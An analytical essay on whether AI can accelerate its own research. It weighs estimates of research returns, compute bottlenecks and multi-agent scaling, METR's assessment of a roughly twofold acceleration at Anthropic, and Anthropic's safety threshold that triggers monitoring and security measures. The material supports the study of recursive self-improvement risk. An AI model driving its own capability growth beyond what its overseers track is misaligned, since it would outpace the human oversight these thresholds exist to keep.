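The most worrying sign for believers in scaling would be smaller gains in ability while compute kept growing, because more money couldn't fix that. If growth in compute slowed first, the cause would be the budget, and progress might resume when chips became cheaper. Companies could also slow down on purpose. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. If progress stalled after such a slowdown, that would not be evidence about the limits of the technology.

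A slowdown would take time to recognize. Lee's three leading models are 4 points apart on Epoch's index, which is more than three months of progress. If the pace halved to 7 points a year, the shortfall would take about seven months to exceed that spread. The index's later path would show what kind of slowdown it was. If the ability to do long tasks follows an S-curve, a halved pace would mean it was only one doubling below its ceiling, or about 5 points by Naam's rule, and the index would almost stop rising within a couple of years. If scarcer compute were the cause, the index could keep rising at 7 points a year for a long time.

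## How strong the loop would have to be

If the growth of compute slows, AI progress will depend more on research, and AI systems can do some of that research themselves. Progress will then speed up by itself only if the returns to research, r, stay above 1. Estimates of r published since 2025 run from about a third to 4. They differ mainly in whether they assume a fixed stock of hardware and whether they describe research today or research done entirely by AI.

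### What past software progress implies

In 2025 Forethought estimated what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed the same. It relied mainly on records of how quickly software had improved and how many people had worked on it. The best records come from image recognition, where Epoch estimated that software efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers, and its median estimate of r is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

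When growth is steady, r equals the doubling time of research effort divided by the doubling time of software efficiency. An r of 1.4 therefore means effort doubled about every 13 months. If the effort that mattered had doubled every 8 months, r would be 0.9 and the loop would fizzle out. If it had doubled every 18 months, r would be 2. A headcount could easily be that far off, because it counts a new graduate the same as an expert and leaves out useful ideas from other fields.

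Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought added a very rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general, since the typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the US grew by about 7% a year.

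Forethought then adjusted these numbers. It thought r might be up to twice as high because better training methods combine with better ways of using a trained model, and perhaps twice as high again because AI systems gain new abilities that efficiency figures miss. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. But past researchers had more hardware every year, which a software-only loop wouldn't have, so Forethought halved the range to 0.5 to 2. These adjustments are the weakest part of the estimate because they come from judgement and each is large enough to move r across the threshold.

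### When experiments run short of hardware

Halving may not be enough, because AI research uses a lot of hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments and other training runs. AI could do far more thinking without adding any chips to test the ideas.

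The effect on the loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of thinking to compute when compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to thinking. Suppose a third of research spending goes to thinking and two-thirds to experiments. The table shows how much research a company would get, compared with today, with far more thinking but the same compute.

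| Elasticity of substitution | With 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times the thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 3.0 | 126 | None |

If the elasticity is below 1, extra thinking soon adds almost nothing and the loop stops, however high r was when hardware was growing. If it is above 1, progress eventually depends almost entirely on thinking, and r keeps its full value. If it is exactly 1, r falls to a third of its value, because thinking accounts for a third of the spending.

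Anson Ho of Epoch and Parker Whitfill of METR worked through this middle case in 2025 using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. Weighting compute at two-thirds gives an r of about 0.96. With compute fixed, r falls to a third of that, 0.32. The same adjustment would reduce Epoch's figure for image recognition from 1.4 to 0.47.

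Ho and Whitfill's result depends heavily on the assumption that the elasticity is 1. Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu have tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute. Both also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

Forethought responds that better software reduces the compute an experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency halved that compute, the supply of experiments would grow along with the supply of thinking, which would remove the problem at any elasticity. This works if researchers can learn what they need from small systems, but not if they have to experiment on systems nearly as large as the best ones. Developers use efficiency gains to make the best systems more capable, so those systems still fill the same number of chips.

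In a 2025 study that Cunningham's group discusses, Gundlach and colleagues found some evidence for the pessimistic case. They estimated that the efficiency of training on text improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Some of the best new methods may therefore work only with more compute than anyone had before, and a company with a fixed stock of chips would run out of new methods it could use. However, researchers may have looked for such methods because they expected to have more compute each year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they could look for other kinds of improvement, though nobody knows how many they would find.

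### Whether today's loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop as it is now, while people still do much of the research. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. In their model it happens if

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

A unit of efficiency is a 2.7-fold improvement, because the model uses natural logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each unit adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set r at 1, because software efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. With these values, the index should rise by about 14 points in a year when training compute and software efficiency both triple, which matches the recent pace Epoch reports.

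Each extra point must then raise research effort by about 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.154). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made the company's research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. That is a gain of about 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop needs. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably smaller. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but seem to be getting stronger.

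The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast software efficiency improves. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate, and the table shows the threshold each one implies if research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Gain in research needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Training on text, small models | 0.4 | 42% |
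| 2.5-fold | Training on text, largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Training on text, the value they used | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All software | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All software, the highest estimate | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a 9% gain per point would be enough. But research effort has probably more than tripled each year recently, since companies now run many more AI agents, and faster growth in effort would lower r again. Pairing a new efficiency figure with an old effort figure therefore exaggerates the strength of the loop.

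The 9% is also an average over sixteen points. If productivity had doubled over the first eleven points and again over the last five, each of those last five would have added about 14%, close to the threshold. In a METR note (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of their model. They describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

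Their calibration also leaves out money. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes better AI. By the same arithmetic, this loop would sustain itself if each extra point raised a company's budget by about 15%. By Todd's figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 4.7-fold in 2025, or about 11% for each of 14 points. That would give the revenue loop a strength of 0.7, which brings the total above 1 when added to the software loop's 0.56. This estimate is very generous, because it attributes all the revenue growth to better models, when much of it came from new customers finding uses for AI. Investors also pay for much of the compute. Still, the case against a self-sustaining loop is much stronger for software alone than for software and investment together.

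Even a loop that passes the threshold may fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one. Overall efficiency can then at most double, no matter how good AI becomes at improving that process. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI is likely to be better at improving code it can test quickly than at designing new kinds of network.

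### Rising costs

Garicano and Imas, the economists Naam cites on AI spending, argued in 2026 that an intelligence explosion is unlikely because AI research shows diminishing returns. They found that companies have paid more for each unit of progress. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Rising costs alone don't show that r is below 1, because the research behind Moore's law also became much more expensive, yet r for chips was well above 1. Spending is also a poor measure of research effort. Companies have competed fiercely for the best AI researchers, and if they pay the same people more for the same work, each unit of progress costs more even though ideas are no harder to find. Falling chip prices have the opposite effect. A company can buy more computing for the same money, so spending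 understates how much effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no standard price index fits AI research. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the extra cost comes from ideas getting harder to find.

### Naam's factor of five to ten

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". He uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, but they roughly estimate that the loop has more than half the necessary strength. Most of the gap probably comes from different estimates of the share of research done by AI.

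Cunningham and colleagues also give a way to estimate this from spending. If companies spend their research money sensibly, the share that goes to running AI agents indicates how much those agents add. The gain from a better model is then this share times γ (gamma), which measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. They put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so a model that scores one point higher is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of the old one.

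If a tenth of research spending goes to AI agents, the strength of the loop is 0.1 × γ × 6.5, or between 0.10 and 0.20. It would have to be five to ten times stronger to reach 1. Naam gives the same range, although he may have used other inputs.

The survey figures give a similar answer. If researchers' work is only a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort by about 60%. Spread over sixteen points, this is about 3% per point, which makes the loop about five times too weak. If researchers are only twice as productive, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the loop is about eleven times too weak.

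Naam's range is therefore a reasonable estimate of the loop's strength today, probably better than the 9% per point. But the loop gets stronger as AI does more of the work.

| Share of research effort that AI agents supply | Strength of the loop if γ is 0.15 | Strength of the loop if γ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 33% (AI does all the thinking, experiments are the rest) | 0.33 | 0.65 |
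| 100% (experiments are no constraint) | 0.98 | 1.95 |

If AI did all the thinking but still needed the same experiments, the loop would be only 1.5 to 3 times too weak. If experiments stopped mattering, it would be at the threshold or well above it. Naam asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away, but we can't tell from the fact that today's loop is five to ten times too weak. That depends on γ and on how much AI research needs experiments, and both are poorly known. Naam agrees that the field needs better data and says he could be wrong.

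### Whether more copies would help

Estimates of a software explosion usually assume that many AI researchers would get much more done than a few. In Forethought's simplest model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. According to Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Alan Chan and colleagues go further in a 2026 paper, assuming that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. The exponent on research effort, λ, is then about 1.4, so the researchers in their model would help one another more than they got in one another's way.

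Naam thinks both assumptions are far too optimistic. In the experiments he reviewed, more agents often solved a problem faster but did little to make harder problems solvable. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. He says the clearest results for large teams are even worse and look logarithmic at best, so each doubling of the team adds only the same fixed amount of output.

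Logarithmic returns can't sustain an explosion if every doubling of efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last. Suppose research starts at a rate of one unit, and each doubling of the number of agents adds another unit to that rate. If each doubling of software efficiency takes 50% more research than the last, progress is a third faster after the first doubling, the same after the second, and back to its original speed after the fourth. If each takes only 15% more, as in chipmaking, progress is three times as fast after six doublings and stays above its original speed for more than twenty. In this example, Naam's argument rules out a runaway but still allows a long period of faster progress.

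The experiments had mixed results. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 tests that compared teams of agents with single agents. On a financial analysis task that agents could split into separate pieces, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse, because each step changed the situation for the next one. Single agents also completed about three times as many tasks as centrally coordinated teams for the same number of tokens.

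AI research contains both kinds of work. A company can test a hundred variations of a training method at once, but it can't build on the best one until it has the results. Every test also uses compute, so a large team of agents may run short of it sooner.

These experiments may not be a good guide to later systems. The study put its agents into fixed arrangements. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages, and the agents decide for themselves how to divide the work. The article suggests that larger swarms could become a new way to turn compute into ability, as longer reasoning did.

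OpenAI says that about 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. That is roughly a hundred years of work for a single agent. Naam replies that the agent count doesn't show how much the last 9,000 added. To learn that, someone would have to give the same problem to 1,000 agents and compare the results.

Tests of swarms are also limited evidence about self-improvement. They compare different numbers of agents with the same ability, while each round of a successful loop would also produce better agents. If γ is high, a company could gain more from slightly better researchers than from many more of them. Naam expects that only conceptual breakthroughs could make the loop sustain itself, and doubts that any number of copies of today's models would produce them.

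### Why human data may mislead

Almost all the estimates of r come from periods when people did the research and their numbers grew at most a few-fold a year. AI could increase the number of researchers a thousandfold in a short time, which nobody has observed in any field. The economists' equation also has no limit on how much researchers can do in parallel. It predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress at once, but they would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The equation therefore probably overstates how much a sudden increase in researchers would achieve.

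Other errors make r look too low. OpenAI uses ideas from universities, where research has probably grown more slowly than at AI companies, so an estimate based only on OpenAI's staff and chips overstates how fast the relevant effort grew. Copies of an AI system could also avoid much of the training and duplicated work that slow human researchers down.

Data may be another hidden input. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better training data. If so, the strength of the loop depends partly on whether AI can produce such data itself. Developers may be able to gain from filtering training text only once, but AI may be able to write an almost unlimited supply of practice problems with checkable answers.

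In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *Iron Makes Iron* mentions critics who observe that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster. The finding therefore doesn't settle the value of r, which is about what would happen without that growth in spending.

### Experiments that could settle it

AI companies could measure how much research depends on compute by randomly assigning some teams more researchers and others more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but say it would be expensive. It would be cheaper to give teams extra AI agents instead of extra people, and cheapest to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

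The survey would have trouble distinguishing between possible elasticities of substitution. With the spending shares used earlier, doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 1.20 if the elasticity is 0.5, 1.26 if it is 1, and 1.30 if it is 2. No manager can guess that precisely, yet the same three elasticities give gains of 1.5, 10 and 126 when thinking increases a thousandfold. Asking about ten times as many researchers would distinguish them better, but managers would have less relevant experience.

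Another experiment would randomly assign researchers to older or newer models and measure how much research they finish. This would test the link that Cunningham and colleagues consider hardest to measure. If the loop were at their 15% threshold, a model sixteen points ahead of another should make roughly ten times as much research possible, a difference even a small trial could detect. The trial couldn't rely on the amount of code written, because a team that writes ten times as much may still be waiting for the same experiments.

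Ho and Whitfill propose randomly varying researchers' compute budgets and testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If the methods usually do, a fixed stock of chips is much less of an obstacle. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the second test needs enough compute to train a leading model, so only a few companies could run it.

Companies could also publish what share of their research spending goes to running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.1% to 10%. By the spending method, the loop would be ten times stronger in the second case.

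## What has been measured inside AI laboratories

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much AI already speeds up AI research, and the companies doing that research hold most of the evidence. Outsiders have relied on trials with volunteer programmers, surveys of how productive people feel, and figures the companies chose to publish. In November 2026, METR published an assessment based on eleven weeks inside Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. These sources measure different things. A programmer who writes code eight times as fast may do less than three times as much research, and the models may improve only slightly faster.

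### Faster programmers

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with open-source developers, randomly assigning each of their tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Kwa, a METR researcher, attributes the slowdown partly to inexperience with the tools, which were also much weaker than today's. Most of the later evidence comes from people's impressions, and this trial shows that people can think AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

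METR then started a second trial but decided it couldn't trust the results. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation that many more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If half of all developers worked twice as fast with AI, the rest gained nothing, and everyone in the first group stayed away, the trial would find no effect. METR therefore thinks its estimate of the speed-up is probably too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who applied, and it couldn't time tasks reliably when developers ran several AI agents at once.

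People turned down paid work rather than give up AI, which suggests that it has become useful. But the developers in the first trial also liked their AI tool, even though it slowed them down.

### What people report

In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, while the median for speed was 3 times. METR expected speed to be higher, because people who can make a chart in a third of the time also make charts they wouldn't have bothered with before. Asked about value at different dates, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. March 2025 is close to the date of METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down. The respondents may have been better at using AI than the developers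 in the trial, or they may have misremembered.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. The median reported gain in the company's own survey was 4 times in March 2026. By October, according to The Indian Express, users of the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what the 4 times figure means if people took the question literally. Anthropic would value its current situation no more than having no AI and employees who could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. The post calls such a gain very unlikely.

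METR also gave the October figure little weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called it very weak evidence, because the answers came from informal, low-effort polls on Slack and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

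The trend in these surveys is more believable than the numbers. If people exaggerate by a similar amount each time, a rise from 4 to 12 still means they are getting more help. But the surveys differed in wording and in who answered them, so even the threefold rise is uncertain.

### From faster code to faster progress

Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the number of lines and not their quality.

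Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time on code before they had AI. In the simplest economic model, research output is then

output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of about 2.83, the square root of 8. Output rises less than code because the reading, thinking and discussion that give code its value haven't increased.

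Making researchers faster does not give them more chips. Kwa uses an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the speed of AI research and development (R&D) grows as labour to the power 0.55 and as compute to the power 0.45. On this estimate, multiplying labour by 2.83 with compute unchanged would multiply the speed of AI R&D by 1.77 (2.83 to the power 0.55).

Kwa does not calculate how much faster models improve overall. Models also get better because companies train them with more compute, and faster research doesn't change how quickly that compute grows. If better software accounts for half of all progress, as Davidson assumed in his calculator, making software progress 1.77 times as fast makes overall progress about 1.39 times as fast.

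| | Taking the code figure at face value | If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 | 4.37 |
| Output per researcher | 2.83 | 2.09 |
| Speed of R&D with the same chips | 1.77 | 1.50 |
| Speed of overall progress | 1.39 | 1.25 |

The last column adjusts for AI using more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa himself calls the central estimate of 1.83 "sketchy".

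The conversion of an eightfold increase in code into a 2.83-fold increase in output per researcher is fairly robust to other assumptions. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could only double the output of both, because researchers would spend all their time on the other work instead of half of it. They would have no use for eight times as much code, so Anthropic's figure is evidence against fixed proportions. Kwa tried elasticities of substitution between code and other work from 0.5 to 2, and the increase in output per researcher stayed between 2.75-fold and 2.91-fold. If AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, he gets 2.33 to 2.66. His central estimate is about 2.5.

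All these versions assume that researchers write extra code only when it is worth their time. Kwa doubts this a little. His colleagues at METR now use AI to make diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another, for example, or to redo all of a project's statistics for a single check, and writing code with AI is fun. If much of Anthropic's extra code is like this, the calculation starts from too high a number. But Kwa assumed that AI helps only with code. If it made researchers even 1.3 times as fast at everything else, 2.83 would rise to 3.22. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions.

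### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) started from the models themselves rather than building up from code. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, estimates of how much more efficient training had become, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

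METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor was nearer 1.3 or 3. Most of the team held this view. METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely because research gets harder as it advances and progress depends heavily on compute, so something else would have had to grow remarkably fast.

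The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models against time and found that the slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times the slope before it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the earlier trend as about 15 points a year and the later one as about 29. Anthropic's models therefore gained roughly as many points in the last year as they used to gain in two.

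Three unreleased models that finished training between July and October raise the estimate. The technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given a factor of about 1.7 without the newest of these models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models can still argue that there was one sudden step and no change in the underlying rate.

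METR also used the company's records to test whether training compute explained the change. Anthropic trains with more compute every year, but steady growth in compute can only explain steady progress. Compute would have had to grow faster after October 2025 than before to explain the steeper slope, and METR is confident that any such acceleration was too small. The finding covers only training compute, not chips for experiments, and more of those would also speed up research.

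### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, outlines the reasoning that survived Anthropic's redactions. METR thinks that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't have kept it going for so long. The timing also fits, since the slope changed at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Anthropic's researchers also described specific ways in which AI had helped. One said they had found promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which ones worked.

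If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made overall progress 1.8 times as fast. In Kwa's chain, that would require software to improve 2.6 times as fast and researchers to get about 5.7 times as much done. This increase in researcher output is twice what Kwa inferred from the code that Anthropic wrote in the spring. It could still be right, because the newest internal models are better than those of the spring and may help with more than code.

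*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives an even higher figure. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She estimates that doubling overall progress requires software to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, which requires researchers to be 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises this last figure to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. By this reasoning, a fixed gain in researchers' speed would raise the pace only for a while, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain the doubled pace. Cotra notes that 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, but this agreement adds little support if the staff's answers are as weak as METR thinks.

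For late 2025, the chain gives a very different result. Anthropic's code per person was then only about 2.5 times its old level, which implies that AI was making overall progress about 1.14 times as fast, far too little to explain a slope that had nearly doubled. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part at that time. For its account to hold, those causes must have faded while AI grew to replace them, with the slope staying high throughout. This is possible, but such a coincidence calls for direct evidence, and readers can't see the evidence METR had.

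So far, AI mostly assists human researchers. Anthropic staff told METR that people still drive the research and that fully autonomous work contributes little, although they see signs that it will soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's finding by saying that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

Anthropic said in September that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the figure is accurate, it implies a modest gain. If Claude did 26% of the work by itself and didn't help with the rest, the research would go about 35% faster, or less if people spent time checking Claude's part. Any further speed-up would have to come from help with the other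 three-quarters. The rise over six months is more striking than the level, though it doesn't show whether Claude's share includes the hard parts of the research.

METR also looked at whether a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data might stop further progress in the next twelve months. It found no evidence of a significant one, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic redacted the details. METR's failure to find a bottleneck in eleven weeks would be much stronger evidence if it had a tested way of recognizing one in advance.

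### A steeper line or a single jump

Toby Ord has offered the strongest alternative reading of the scores, according to Rodriguez. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this jump, he finds that the trend since October 2025 is only about 1.4 times as steep as before.

One unusually good model could have produced about half of the apparent acceleration. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Mythos Preview as more than eight months of progress in two months, or at least six months more than the trend would have brought. At the old rate of 15 points a year, six months is 7.5 points. Without those points, the last year's gain would be about 21 or 22 points instead of 29, which is 1.4 times the old rate. This estimate is rough because the post used its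 own trend line.

METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out. Compute can grow at a steady average rate and still reach the models in steps, when a company saves up for one very large run. If such a step came just after October 2025, with none in the eighteen months before it, the early slope would look too shallow and the later one too steep. One reason METR gives for why its estimate may be too high is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

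METR rejected the idea that the jump explains everything, and the charts support METR on this point. dprkay redrew METR's chart several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, the models improved suddenly and then continued to improve faster than before, as they would if Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos in their research.

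METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and different sets of benchmarks and models.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Anthropic's models without the newest internal ones | 1.7 |
| A jump at Mythos and a steeper slope, dprkay | 1.6 |
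| A one-off jump discounted, Ord | 1.4 |
| Models from all developers, METR | 1.4 |

All of these are above 1, so the scores do point to some acceleration. They don't establish a doubling.

METR offers two possible explanations for the last row. Anthropic's earlier models may have lagged behind its rivals', so part of its recent speed may come from catching up, which is easier than discovering something new. Or its models may be less tuned to popular benchmarks than other companies' models, so comparing them would understate Anthropic's progress. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but Rodriguez reports that the data convinced him.

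Forecasting AI Futures suggests that Anthropic may optimize its models more for the tests in its internal index, which would make their scores higher than Epoch's independent ones. If the scores were inflated by a constant amount, the slope wouldn't change, but if the inflation grew, progress would look faster than it was. The index also contains only tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend beyond such tasks to messier work.

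METR thinks the index also sometimes understates progress. Rodriguez writes that the rise in Anthropic's scores on mathematics tests has hardly sped up, while AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answers Ord by saying that the scores were the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR says that the redacted material made it take the twofold figure more seriously. It also says that much of this material has several plausible interpretations, that researchers at both organizations are unsure how to combine it, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

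In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He justified them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He added that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions and that many of them matched his. "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much," he wrote.

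The second reason is serious if METR is right, because a list of the methods that doubled one company's pace would be useful to its rivals. But it means the more important the finding is, the less of the evidence anyone else can examine. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't show the evidence to a few other independent experts under the same conditions.

METR's independence matters more when readers have to take its word. It accepts no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic gave it free access to models for the work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw from the work. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social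 ties to people at AI companies, and that its access depends on the companies' cooperation.

It isn't clear which way these pressures would push. A company about to sell shares to the public might like to hear that its research is speeding up, but not that this may be dangerous. Many of METR's staff were also worried about rapid progress before they joined, which could have influenced how they read ambiguous evidence. However, METR had expected to find little acceleration and changed its mind.

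### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

These estimates matter for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of its rate of progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI doing the research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Rodriguez says that by then Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

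In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling its pace and had mainly sped up engineering rather than research judgement. In August it reported a substantial gain from AI, though still less than a doubling. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less sure of this, because its most concrete tests were nearing their maximum scores.

According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the August report put Anthropic's central estimate just below 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

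The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when the plausible range is 1.3 to 3. The threshold depends on a number that nobody can measure to within 30%, so the company has a lot of room to decide when it has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

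In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed it already had. Rodriguez reports that a later filing says Anthropic has crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and that the company is evaluating the implications.

The threshold concerns the speed of progress, so a company that doubles its pace and stays there would cross it without an intelligence explosion, which requires the pace to keep rising. METR sees hints that some of Anthropic's growth rates have risen further in recent months, but one year of data is hardly enough to tell whether those rates are still rising or have settled at a new level.

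### Slower gains at OpenAI

OpenAI also published data on its own research in November, with much more modest results. Mother Jones reports that on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving. OpenAI's data were also richer than what METR was able to publish. Its researchers still found AI valuable, and many employees use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day.

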